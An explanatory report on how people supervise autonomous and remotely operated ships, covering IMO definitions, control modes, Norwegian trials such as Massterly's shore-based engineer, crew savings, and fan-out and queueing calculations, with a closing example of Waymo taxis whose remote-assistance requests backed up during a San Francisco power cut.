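# Human supervision of autonomous vessels: what automation frees operators to do, and what can go wrong

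## What autonomous ships and their remote operators do

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines an autonomous ship, or Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS), as one that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. Computers on board may hold its course, detect other traffic and steer around it, or run the engine. People supervise these systems from the bridge or from a remote operations centre on shore, which exchanges data and commands with the ship over radio and satellite links. IMO's definition is in chapter 4 of the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous cargo ships that it adopted in May 2026 and has not yet made binding. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

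The phrase "to a varying degree" makes the definition broad. It can include both a ship with nobody aboard and one whose officers stand on the bridge while engineers run the machinery from shore. IMO reserves the name for ships on which autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do, so more automation alone does not make a ship autonomous in this sense. The distinction is not always easy to draw, because an ordinary autopilot already does a helmsman's work.

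### The jobs on a ship

On a conventional ship, the master commands two departments and is responsible for the ship, the people, the cargo and the marine environment. Deck officers navigate the ship. They plan the route, fix the ship's position and take it safely past hazards and traffic. The officer in charge of a bridge watch relies on a lookout to watch and listen, and on a helmsman or an autopilot to steer. That officer also decides when to alter course for another ship under COLREG, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Engineers look after the propulsion, generators and other machinery. *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, also includes cargo work, maintenance and emergency handling among the processes that keep a ship in operation.

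Most of these jobs can be handed to a machine or a person ashore without handing over the others. Cameras, radar and image-recognition software can keep the lookout while an officer on the bridge steers. Engine sensors can send their readings to an engineer on land even if the ship has a full deck crew. IMO splits navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring, any or all of which may be autonomous or remotely operated. Anchoring, towing and mooring are also independent of one another. DNV, a classification society (a body that checks ships against technical rules), separates functions too. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) explains that DNV has separate notations for navigation, engineering, operations and safety, each with a mode of operation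 and a place of control.

Even a single job can be split between humans and software. IMO lists acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and implementing it as distinct control actions, and a human or software may be responsible for each. In collision avoidance, for instance, radar may find the other ship, software may calculate how close it will come, an officer may choose the manoeuvre and the autopilot may carry it out.

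Command is the exception. A person ashore can hold it, but software cannot, because under the MASS Code every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its mode of operation.

For these reasons, the word "autonomous" describes functions better than whole ships. *Ships and marine technology* (2022), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO/TS 23860), advises against using "autonomy" without specifying the processes, period or conditions it applies to. In ISO's usage, automation counts as autonomy only if it has been designed and verified to work without human assistance. An older scale, which IMO drew up in 2018 and which Jung and colleagues describe as a foundation for later research, graded entire ships in four degrees: crewed ships with automated processes and decision support, remotely controlled ships with seafarers on board, remotely controlled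 ships without seafarers on board, and fully autonomous ships. A ship that steers itself at sea and takes its commands from shore in harbour would move between those degrees several times a day.

### People, places and limits

A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. ISO notes that the centre's parts may be at different sites. A remote operator is a qualified person who operates some or all of a ship's functions from such a centre.

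A remote operator's job is still much like standing watch on a ship. Jung and colleagues conclude that, with very few exceptions, anyone who monitors a ship from shore and intervenes in its control needs the same qualifications as a seafarer. They propose additional training for navigators, engineers and system administrators. The UK government's *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* gives guidance for remotely operated unmanned vessels on shifts that prevent fatigue, screen breaks with fresh air and natural light, and overlapping watches that allow a full handover.

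Chapter 4 of the MASS Code does not define the master. The glossary by Jung and colleagues defines the master as the officer with the highest authority and responsibility on board a ship. Under the MASS Code, however, the master may work from a remote operations centre, although the master should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may serve in turn during a voyage. The master of an autonomous ship is therefore the one person responsible for it at a given time, on board or ashore.

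A ship's operational envelope describes its capabilities and limitations. It covers the sea area, traffic, connectivity and weather in which the ship may operate, and how people and systems divide the work. Each system also has its own narrower range, called the operational design domain. If salt spray obscures the cameras' view, the camera system has left its domain, but the ship may still be able to continue within its envelope on radar. IMO calls this a degraded state. When the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it enters a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance, which could be lying at anchor or holding position. This state is meant to keep people, other ships and the environment from harm until normal operation resumes.

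### From monitoring to direct control

ISO sorts the work of operators into four control modes, which differ in how far a person reaches into the ship's decisions.

In *monitoring*, the operator follows the situation without influencing any necessary process. Turning a camera or inspecting a trend in engine readings still counts as monitoring. In *strategic control*, the operator gives instructions to a whole fleet, such as to slow down whenever visibility is poor, much as a master leaves standing orders on a conventional ship.

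In *tactical control*, the operator changes a condition for a particular purpose on a particular voyage, and the software works out how to meet it. In ISO's example, the operator sets a new minimum for the closest point of approach, which is the smallest distance that will separate two ships as they pass, and the system plans the avoiding manoeuvre. In *direct control*, the operator sets a specific function or parameter, such as by moving a waypoint that the software would otherwise have chosen or changing which generator is on standby. Steering the ship by hand from shore is also direct control.

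The modes can change during a voyage and differ between functions. For example, a navigator may control the rudder directly while a colleague only monitors the engine.

When not controlling the ship directly, the operator practises supervisory control, which means watching automation do a task and intervening when needed. This is familiar at sea, where a master who sleeps while a junior officer keeps the bridge watch has also handed over the task but remains responsible for it.

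How much the software tells the operator depends on its level of autonomy. Jung and colleagues reproduce a proposal to the IMO with three levels above manual operation. At the "delegated" level, the software needs the operator's permission before it acts. At the "supervised" level, it acts without permission but informs the operator of every decision. At the "autonomous" level, it informs the operator only in an emergency or when the ship's systems are outside defined parameters. Each higher level requires less of the operator's attention but leaves the operator knowing less about what the ship has been doing.

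### A voyage from berth to berth

The *Sula* is an invented coastal container ship with no crew on board. It sails ninety nautical miles between two ports in about eight hours. A navigator, an engineer and the ship's master work in the remote operations centre. At sea, an autonomous navigation system steers the ship. Such a system can navigate the ship under specified conditions without human intervention. The table uses the layout of a form in the MASS Code, on which the authorities record who performs and who supervises a function in each phase of a voyage.

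| Stage | Who or what steers | Who or what watches | Navigator's control mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | Navigator, from shore | Master, with warning software | Direct |
| Open water | Autonomous navigation system | Navigator | Monitoring |
| Crossing vessel | Autonomous navigation system | Navigator | Tactical |
| Berthing | Navigator, from shore | Master, with warning software | Direct |

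Before departure, the master checks and approves the voyage plan, because under the MASS Code the navigation system should not be able to use an unapproved plan. Dockworkers release the mooring lines. The navigator steers the *Sula* out between ferries and yachts using a joystick and camera views, and software sounds an alarm if anything comes too close. Automation runs the engine throughout the voyage, and the engineer monitors the readings.

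The navigator hands over the steering after the ship passes the last buoy. The autonomous navigation system then follows the route within fixed limits and keeps a lookout by radar and camera. Nothing happens for three hours that needs a person. The saving in labour would come from this time, part of which the navigator could spend on a second ship.

In the fourth hour a tanker approaches from starboard on a crossing course. COLREG requires the *Sula* to keep out of the way. The system calculates that the two ships would pass only 0.3 nautical miles apart, and plans a turn to starboard to pass half a mile clear of the tanker's stern. It also alerts the master, since the turn departs from the voyage plan. The navigator has noticed a tug following the tanker and raises the minimum distance to one mile. The system plans a wider turn and carries it out. If the tanker had suddenly swung towards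 the *Sula*, the navigator could have overridden the system and steered by hand. IMO wants the override to be simple, immediate in effect and independent of the system it overrides.

At the destination, an automatic berthing system should bring the ship alongside, but the wind has risen above the system's limit. The *Sula* is still within its operational envelope, which allows berthing by remote control in stronger winds, so the navigator takes over and brings it in. If the link to shore had also failed, the *Sula* would have had to enter a fallback state and anchor off the port by itself.

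### Taking the task back

The navigator had been following the approach to the berth and could take over without much delay. But if the navigator had been busy with a second ship when the tanker swung round, they would first have had to regain situational awareness. This means perceiving what is happening around the ship and in its systems, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. The navigator would have had to find the tanker on the screen, recognize that it was turning towards the *Sula*, and predict where both ships would be in a few minutes.

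IMO applies the term "situational awareness" to software as well as people, and expects the navigation system to maintain it adequately. Even when the system's picture of the situation is correct, the operator has to build their own from displays, without feeling the deck move or seeing out of the bridge windows.

How long an operator has to respond depends on the function. Jung and colleagues draw on a scheme by Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, of the AUTOSHIP research project. The response deadline is the time within which somebody must act to keep the process safe. The maximum response time is the longest the operator should need to reach the controls, gain situational awareness and be ready to act. The arrangement is safe only if the maximum response time is no longer than the deadline. An alarm about a rising engine temperature may leave twenty minutes, enough for an engineer to get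 up from a rest and walk to the controls. A ship that runs too close to the side of a channel can suddenly sheer off course as the flow of water around the hull changes. The deadline is then under a minute, so the navigator must already be at hand.

Under the MASS Code, the operators responsible for a ship should always be able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, with ample time and sufficient information to do so. Yet handing a task to the ship saves labour only if the operator stops attending to it for a while. The more ships one person covers (researchers call the number a person can manage "fan-out"), the less that person is likely to know about any one of them when they have to step in. The central question in supervising autonomous ships is how much attention an operator can withdraw from a ship and still take over in time.

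## Which tasks automation takes over and what this saves

How closely an operator must watch a ship depends on the task. By mid-2026, one engineer ashore was overseeing the machinery of three Norwegian cargo ships, while officers remained on the bridges. Survey vessels were sailing with nobody aboard, but people on land watched them continuously. Savings can come from having one person cover several ships, or from replacing a large ship with a smaller one when nobody has to live on board.

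### Engine monitoring

Software already does much of the minute-by-minute work in an engine room. It starts and stops generators, balances the electrical load and raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. The engineer checks the readings, investigates alarms and repairs what breaks. The engineer can do all of this except the repairs from a desk on land.

The clearest example is three ships operated by Massterly, a joint venture between the technology supplier Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship, carries fertiliser from Porsgrunn to Brevik. *Marit* and *Therese* cross the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten for the grocery company ASKO. RINA's *Shifting the chief engineer role from ship to shore* describes them as 66-metre battery-electric freight barges.

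In 2024 DNV granted approval in principle, a preliminary finding that a concept is workable, for moving the chief engineer's post to Massterly's remote operations centre in Horten. Under the terms Kongsberg Maritime set out, DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority would oversee a test period in which one engineer would monitor and control the power management, ballast water and deck machinery of all three ships. The master and the navigator would stay on board, in contact by radio and camera, until the engineer's move had full approval.

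Kongsberg Maritime expected that approval within the year, although RINA reported a trial period of two years. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly received approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025 and of two vessels per operator in October 2025, and began a trial with three in February 2026. It does not name the body that gave these approvals. In June 2026, *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the research institute SINTEF, reported that one chief engineer ashore was overseeing three ships that were sailing without a chief engineer on board. It does not identify the ships, though the description fits Massterly's three, or say whether the arrangement is still a trial.

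During a quiet shift, the engineer sees a combined view of the three ships. When one of them has a problem, the display switches to focus on that ship. Kenneth Vestly, the technician who worked the first three-ship shift, coordinated with the bridge teams on all three vessels and said that this dialogue made the system work. The trial therefore tests whether one engineer can cover three crewed ships. Covering three uncrewed ships would be harder, because nobody on board could check a leaking pipe.

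### Why engineers moved ashore before navigators

Jarle Coll Blomhoff of DNV called remote machinery support "a first natural step", since much of a ship's engineering already runs automatically. A chief engineer already works from screens and would do the same ashore, while a navigator who moved ashore would lose the view from the bridge windows.

Engineers usually have longer to respond than navigators because machinery faults tend to develop more slowly than dangers in traffic and show up in sensor data. A bearing that is wearing out may run a little hotter every day, so an engineer can spot the trend and plan a repair for the next port call, whereas a yacht can turn across the bow without any such warning.

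The engineer sometimes has no more time than the navigator. For example, if the power fails in a narrow channel, the ship may lose propulsion and steering at once. Some faults are also easier to hear or smell than to read from a gauge, so Squarehead Technology is piloting microphones in the machinery space of the uncrewed survey vessel *Reach Remote 1*. Software looks for unusual patterns in the sound and passes them to the operators in Horten, according to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Uncrewed maritime operations accelerating rapidly across Norwegian ocean technology sector*.

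Massterly's cargo ships are a favourable case because they run on batteries. Diesel ships have fuel, lubrication and exhaust systems that need more manual work, so one engineer on shore might not be able to cover as many ships.

### Lookout, route keeping and collision avoidance

SINTEF says the next goal is to get approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. This would require automation or people on land to take over the entire bridge watch.

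Kalevi Tervo of the technology company ABB argues in MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) that an electronic *lookout*, which watches for other craft by camera and radar, is most useful when little is changing, such as in good weather on the open sea. People make mistakes at such times out of boredom and fatigue. Tervo suggests that officers could leave the bridge unattended under certain conditions.

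But human lookouts do more than report what they see. Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant who worked with Tervo on a research project, points out that they know the passage plan and the expected traffic, and may step in when the officer is occupied with something else. He thinks a digital crew member would have to be very sophisticated to do the same. For now, electronic lookouts mainly assist people. On the Norwegian ferry *Skopphorn*, for example, Squarehead is testing microphones that pick up vessels beyond the range of human hearing.

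Automation of *route keeping* is more advanced, because autopilots have held courses for decades. Newer systems can follow a whole route, leaving the operator to approve the plan and watch for conditions that no longer suit it. *Mariner X*, a nine-metre vessel from Maritime Robotics, sailed more than 500 nautical miles from Trondheim to Kårstø in nearly a week with nobody on board. Nordic USV has completed around 10,000 nautical miles of uncrewed operations in 2026. Small vessels can therefore travel far without a crew, but these voyages don't show that their operators were free to do other work. People ashore monitored and controlled *Mariner X* continuously, and Nordic USV controls its vessel *Kuling* directly from Bergen.

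In *collision avoidance*, the software proposes or carries out a manoeuvre, and the officer or remote operator has to judge whether it makes sense. Suppliers sell these systems, and their tests are encouraging. Anschütz ran more than 250 collision scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord and said that every function of its system performed excellently. Robosys Automation and the Australian Maritime College asked people in a bridge simulator to distinguish courses set by humans from courses set by software. According to Robosys, the software chose courses in the middle of the range, while the humans chose more extreme ones.

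These results do not show how much work the systems save. Researchers would have to compare the same officers' workload with and without the system in the same traffic. Anschütz reported how well its system detected targets and planned manoeuvres, and Robosys reported how closely its software resembled human navigators. An aid can add work if the officer checks each suggestion against the radar and the view outside, and it saves none if nobody uses it. According to MarineLink's summary of its 2025 annual report, the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that people can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to a problem.

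Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built a workstation for steering vessels from shore, with a 225-degree display, spatial sound and controls that give feedback by touch. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that, in tests on the small ferry *milliAmpere1*, such features reduced operators' cognitive load and improved their situational awareness. However, the workstation's designers ran the study themselves. The study also concerned remote control by a person, so its results don't apply to an officer who lets software avoid the traffic.

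### Berthing and cargo handling

Automatic berthing is in partial use. Skipsrevyen's *A recognition of a long collaboration* reports that by 2024 automation had taken over much of the work around arrival and departure on Massterly's three cargo ships. gCaptain describes a more complete demonstration, in which a Norwegian fish farm support vessel undocked by itself, sailed between islands while avoiding other vessels, and docked again. A crew was on board for safety and regulatory reasons, and a captain and an engineer in Ålesund sometimes controlled the vessel remotely.

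The operator still has to watch the approach and be ready to take over, and somebody has to secure the ship unless the port has automatic mooring equipment.

Automation of cargo handling is at an earlier stage. The manufacturer MacGregor has developed a crane that uses cameras and laser sensors to find containers and that compensates for the ship's movement. It showed the crane in June 2026 at a demonstration by SEAMLESS, a European research project on automated short-sea and inland shipping.

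### From three engineers to a crew for the fleet

If the navigator and the captain follow the engineer ashore, a single shore crew is to operate Massterly's three ships as one fleet. SEAMLESS is developing displays for this kind of work. SINTEF, the project's technical coordinator, says the crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show the detailed overview that operators now have of *Reach Remote 1*. If several ships have problems at once, a second crew steps in.

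The project demonstrated fleet management in the Oslofjord in late May 2026, and MacGregor's *SEAMLESS DUC1* gives 3 June as the date of the public event in Horten. SINTEF concluded that managing several vessels as one fleet is feasible in real-world conditions. ALICE's *SEAMLESS demonstrates solutions for autonomous maritime logistics* (2026) reports that visitors to the event saw the crane, two planning platforms and a remote operations centre that combined navigation, sensor and logistics data in one interface. Neither SINTEF nor ALICE reports how many ships took part, how long one crew supervised them or how hard the crew worked. The demonstration is evidence that the parts work together, but it does not measure the labour saved. The project's next trial will take place on the inland waterways between Rotterdam, Antwerp-Bruges and Duisburg.

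Regular service has progressed more slowly. Kongsberg Maritime and its partners intend *Marit* to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but in June 2026 the ship was still awaiting final approval and had two people on board who could take control if necessary. According to Ship Technology, Kongsberg and other companies were aiming in 2018 for fully autonomous operations by 2020.

### Survey work

Some survey vessels now operate with no crew on board. They map the seabed, inspect pipelines or measure gas reservoirs, often with a remotely operated underwater vehicle. The vessel holds its position or follows survey lines, and people on land supervise it, steer the underwater vehicle and check the data.

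*Reach Remote 1* is a 24-metre vessel that Kongsberg Maritime designed for the Norwegian company Reach Subsea. Its captain works in Massterly's centre in Horten, and the pilot of its underwater vehicle works elsewhere. When the vessel started work in April 2025, people on a support ship monitored it. On 11 October 2025 it left Kristiansund without a support ship for the first time, bound for a Shell gas field in the Norwegian Sea, Riviera reports. The Norwegian Maritime Authority had first required extensive reports and risk assessments, according to Kongsberg Maritime. British regulators later accepted the vessel's Norwegian certification so it could inspect gas infrastructure in UK waters.

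The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) calls *Reach Remote 1* "fully autonomous", but Reach Subsea's chief operating officer speaks of "remotely controlled unmanned operations". The difference matters for labour because a vessel with nobody aboard may still occupy a captain for a whole shift.

Other survey companies also keep people at the controls or close to them. Fugro operates the 18-metre *Blue Eclipse 1* in the North Sea from Aberdeen. OMS Group opened a remote operations centre in Singapore in September 2026 and employs certified master mariners to pilot its vessels under continuous watch (MarineLink, *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*, 2026).

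Ocean Infinity goes further towards sharing operators between vessels. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Carsten Haagensen (2026), a president at the company, describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East in which an onshore control centre oversees several uncrewed vessels at once. He stresses that operators still monitor the vessels and intervene when required. He does not give the number of vessels or operators, so the ratio is unknown.

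### How many people this saves

SINTEF states that *Reach Remote 1* reduces crew requirements by 75%, but gives no source or measurement for the figure. SINTEF works with Kongsberg Maritime on autonomous shipping, so it is not a disinterested party. Reach Subsea's own earlier estimate amounts to a smaller cut of about 67%. Marine Technology News' *Reach Subsea Working on Unmanned Surface Vehicles for ROV Ops Support* reported the company's statement, made while the vessel was still in development, that a project with 30 to 50 people on a conventional subsea ship would need one third of the personnel (10 to 17 people), all of them on land.

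Most of this saving probably comes from switching to a smaller ship. Forty people offshore need cabins, meals and a hull large enough to hold them, and some of the crew are there to look after the rest. A cargo ship cannot shrink in the same way, because it still has to carry cargo. SINTEF accepts this and argues that cargo ships need to be independent enough for one crew to oversee several.

Crew numbers on Massterly's ships show what that might save. Each ship began with five or six people on board and had three by 2024, before the engineer moved ashore. The company's Roger Trinterud linked the reduction to automated arrival and departure and to monitoring from the control centre. Sharing an engineer ashore then reduces the crew on board from three to two. The table below shows the effect for all three ships if one person ashore could fill each role.

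| Stage | People on board | People ashore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers on board | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| One engineer ashore | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| One navigator ashore as well | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| One master ashore as well | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Sharing one engineer across the three ships saves two of the nine posts, or 22%. The last two rows are hypothetical, since nobody has yet shown that one navigator or one master can cover these three ships. The table counts only the people on duty at one time, so it leaves out relief crews, maintenance and administration, which may offset some of the savings.

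All the crew figures come from the companies involved or their research partners. Measuring the savings independently would mean counting the hours worked on board and ashore for a survey or a year of voyages, and comparing them with the hours for the same job on a conventional ship.

Other figures measure time at sea rather than labour. The company DeepOcean managed an underwater operation from Haugesund in one 12-hour shift. It said that such work would normally keep people offshore for up to two weeks, according to Offshore Engineer's *DeepOcean Carries Out First Onshore-Managed Subsea Intervention* (2026). The staff who worked from land benefited because they could go home afterwards. But a project vessel was still at sea with a second underwater vehicle, and people who are on board for two weeks don't spend all that time working on one task.

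### Safety, recruitment and attention

The best supported of the other claims is that fewer people face danger at sea, since the operators work ashore in Horten. It is harder to establish that the vessel is as safe for everyone else. Reach Subsea says that *Reach Remote 1* has shown maritime safety and situational awareness at least equal to those of crewed vessels, and that its permit to sail alone validates this. The permit shows only that the authorities accepted the company's evidence. A few months of solo sailing by one vessel provide too little data to compare its accident rate with that of crewed vessels.

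Companies also hope to relieve the shortage of officers. SINTEF cites a 2021 forecast by the shipping associations BIMCO and ICS that the industry would be short of around 89,000 officers by 2026. Moving officers ashore reduces the number needed only if each officer covers more than one ship. According to Jung and colleagues, remote operators who may intervene need nearly the same qualifications as seafarers, so shore centres recruit from the same pool. Most of Massterly's 32 employees in 2024 were sailors.

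Moving the work ashore could enlarge the pool of potential operators, because they can live at home. Håvard Nordahl of SINTEF also points out that someone who uses a wheelchair could work on a bridge ashore. Whether employers can offer such jobs depends on how they combine tasks. For example, the job advertisement *AUTONOMOUS SHIPPING* is for an engineer in Norway who would both oversee a group of vessels from shore and carry out repairs. Applicants must meet the medical standards for seafarers.

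Haagensen mainly argues that automation frees people from repetitive tasks for work that needs judgement and problem solving. This is plausible for specialists, who can advise several projects from one office instead of spending weeks on a single ship, but less certain for those who supervise the vessels. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's report describes people as poor monitors who find other things to do when they are under-stimulated. An operator whose screen shows nothing unusual for three hours may give the freed attention to a second ship or to a phone.

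### Work that moves ashore

Some of the work moves from the ship to land. Sensor readings and video that a crew would have used on board have to reach people in several places. Reach Subsea built its own platform to share them with pilots and clients. Its vice-president, Bjørg Mathisen Døving, said the hardest lesson was how to organize the company around the vessel. Staff had to rethink logistics and coordinate several locations. They also had to deal with seagulls that nested on the satellite antennas and disrupted the connection.

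Engineers now travel from Horten to fix technical problems on *Yara Birkeland*, according to Kongsberg, and Massterly advertised in 2024 for a maintenance crew to be based there. On a conventional ship, an engineer who notices a worn pump can often replace it during the voyage. If the engineer is ashore, someone has to schedule a visit for when the ship is in port and bring the part.

Supervising automation also requires additional skills. Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* lists data interpretation, software and systems engineering alongside maritime experience, and warns that too much data can overload an operator. Haagensen says remote work is more demanding in many ways, because staff must design recovery procedures in advance and make decisions from data without seeing the ship.

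In 2024, when Massterly was still building up its organization around a handful of vessels, Trinterud did not expect automation to reduce the need for seafarers by very much. Skipsrevyen reported that the total number of people involved would not be much lower, because there would be more tasks to do on land. Some of Massterly's new work, such as writing procedures and setting up the control centre, need not grow much with each ship that joins the fleet, though repairs and port visits will. A larger fleet could therefore bring savings that three ships do not, provided that each operator can cover enough ships.

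## Calculating how many vessels one operator can supervise

The usual estimate comes from research on ground robots and uses two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a vessel can run acceptably without attention from the operator. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to the vessel before leaving it alone again. Together they give the fan-out, or number of vehicles one operator can handle:

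fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a vessel runs unattended for 110 minutes and then needs the operator for 10. During those 110 minutes, the operator can attend to eleven other vessels for 10 minutes each, so one operator can supervise twelve vessels in total. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) derive the formula in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time (here, 110 minutes).

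Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start instead from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. In the example, each vessel takes up 10 minutes out of every 120, or one twelfth, so twelve vessels would take up all of the operator's time.

### What the two times depend on

A vessel's neglect time depends on its surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that crosses a field of trees and rocks and stops whenever it meets one. The denser the obstacles, the sooner it stops and needs a person. Traffic would have a similar effect at sea. The *Sula* could run unattended for three hours in open water, but perhaps only for a few minutes among the ferries outside a port. Any fan-out figure therefore applies only to the waters and weather it was calculated for.

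The neglect time, which is how long an operator can leave a vessel alone, also depends on the standard of performance required. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher standard shortens it. A company that wants its ships to pass others at least a mile away will need its operators to step in more often than a company that accepts half a mile. Olsen and Goodrich also found that people who doubt a robot's abilities leave it alone for less time.

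The formula applies to identical vessels whose tasks don't affect one another. For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run alone long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose the operator in the example also supervises a harbour ferry that can run unattended for only 15 minutes. Dealing with one cargo ship takes 10 minutes, but dealing with two could take 20, which would leave the ferry without help for too long. An operator who could handle twelve cargo ships can therefore handle only one in addition to the ferry.

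Even for identical ships, twelve is an upper limit, because supervising that many would keep the operator busy without a break for the whole shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70% of the time. Keeping below that level would reduce the number in the example to eight.

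### Adding waiting time

The basic formula has no place for delays between the moment a vessel needs help and the moment the operator turns to it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Some waiting comes from queues. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if a second ship needs a new route while the operator is planning one for the first, the second ship has to wait.

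A vessel may also wait because nobody has noticed it needs help. This can happen when the operator is too busy to look, or when a quiet shift has made them bored or complacent. The delay may be longer than in a queue, because the operator doesn't know there is a reason to hurry.

Switching between vessels also takes time, because the operator has to regain situational awareness of each one. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time because they could not tell from mouse clicks when an operator had regained awareness and started solving the problem.

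If each vessel in the example waits 10 minutes on average, the calculation becomes 110 ÷ 20 + 1, or 6.5, so the operator can handle six vessels instead of twelve. This is a rough allowance for delay, because the operator works on one vessel while another waits. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

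In a simulation used to estimate the effect of waiting, 12 people each supervised four military drones. Including the waits lowered the calculated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36% even when the software carried out the main actions unless the person vetoed them. Time when the person had not noticed that a drone needed attention made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

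The percentages may not apply to ships. Only three people used each version of the software, and the simulated missions ran several times faster than real ones. A ship's operator would usually have more time to notice a problem, but would also spend longer watching screens while nothing happens.

Olsen and Goodrich suspect that switching between robots sets the main limit, however capable the robots are. Their preliminary experiments strongly suggested that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, partly because the operator has to find the one that most needs attention. Interaction time measured with a single vessel may therefore be too short for a fleet, so Olsen and Goodrich suggest calculating it from a trial with several robots. If an operator can manage only six vessels that each run for 110 minutes, the effective interaction time is 110 ÷ 5, or 22 minutes, even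 if each vessel seemed to need only 10.

Software can choose which vessel the operator checks next, but this has risks. If it shows each vessel in turn, one in trouble may have to wait. If it ranks them by urgency, a poor ranking can keep directing the operator to a vessel that nobody can help. The operator may also need longer to understand a situation if they don't know why the software selected that vessel.

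### The chance that two vessels need help at once

How long the queues become depends on how often needs overlap. If they arise independently, each vessel in the example needs help one twelfth of the time, and the binomial distribution gives the chance that several need it together. With six vessels, the chances at any given moment are:

- No vessel needs help: (11/12)⁶ = 59.3%
- Exactly one needs help: 6 × (1/12) × (11/12)⁵ = 32.4%
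- Two or more need help: 100% − 59.3% − 32.4% = 8.3%

The second line has a factor of six because any of the six vessels could be the one that needs help. The same calculation for other fleets gives the second column of the table.

| Vessels | Two or more need help at a given moment | Another vessel already needs help when one calls | Average wait for one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 2 minutes |
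| 6 | 8% | 35% | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 26% | 62% | 23 minutes |

With six vessels, two or more need help at the same time for 8% of the shift, or about 40 minutes in eight hours. A vessel that calls for help is more likely than that to have to wait, because the chance that at least one of the other five already needs help is 1 − (11/12)⁵, or 35%.

The average waits come from a standard queueing model for one repairer looking after several machines. In this model, the running and handling times are exponentially distributed with means of 110 and 10 minutes, and vessels wait until the operator is free. With these waits in Cummings and Mitchell's formula, the operator can cover seven vessels. An eighth would raise the average wait to almost 10 minutes, and the formula would then give a limit of only 6.6 vessels. These figures don't include the time the operator takes to notice a call.

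### Why averages mislead

Safety depends on whether help arrives within the time budget, which starts with the alert. If one operator covers six vessels with an average wait of six minutes, help may come soon enough for an engine that is slowly overheating but too late for a ship that is sheering off course in a channel.

The average also doesn't show long waits. If one ship's steering system fails and the operator has to guide the ship by hand for an hour, the other five have no operator for that hour. A company would need to know how often a wait exceeds the time budget, which depends on the longest interactions as well as the typical ones.

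The biggest problem is that ships often need help at the same time for the same reason. Fog can obscure the cameras on every ship along a coast. A storm may push several ships towards their operating limits, and ships that serve the same port meet the same dense traffic. If the ships share software, one fault may affect them all. A network failure is even harder to handle, because the operator loses contact with the ships just when they need help. Each ship then has to rely on its own fallback state, and many may need attention when the connection returns.

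Suppose that fog makes all six vessels in the example need help at the same moment. If their needs were independent, the chance of this would be (1/12)⁶, or about one in three million. The operator starts helping the first vessel immediately and another every ten minutes, so the last one waits 50 minutes. With twelve vessels, the last would wait 110 minutes.

If every ship has a time budget of 15 minutes, the operator can reach only two in time, the first immediately and the second after 10 minutes. The third would wait 20 minutes. For an event that affects the whole fleet, the calculation therefore uses the time budget instead of neglect time.

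The fog may also change the two times. If each ship can run for only 20 minutes before it needs another 10 minutes of attention, the basic formula gives a fan-out of three. An operator with six ships would fall further behind until the fog lifted.

Long-term records could easily miss this. Over a month of continuous running, each ship in the example needs about 60 hours of attention. One extra 10-minute call because of fog would barely change that total, so the formula would still give twelve vessels. Porathe writes in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* that the MUNIN research project on unmanned ships planned for one operator to monitor up to six ships "during relaxed conditions". Planners who use such a figure also need one for bad conditions.

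### The San Francisco power cut

Simultaneous demand on remote workers has already occurred with driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go on.

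Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that the power cut caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests built up and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it began operating, and said they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its account does not give the number of requests or how long the cars waited.

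The trouble grew over several hours. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing that the cars had few problems in the early stages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By evening, more of them were reaching dark traffic signals and requesting checks.

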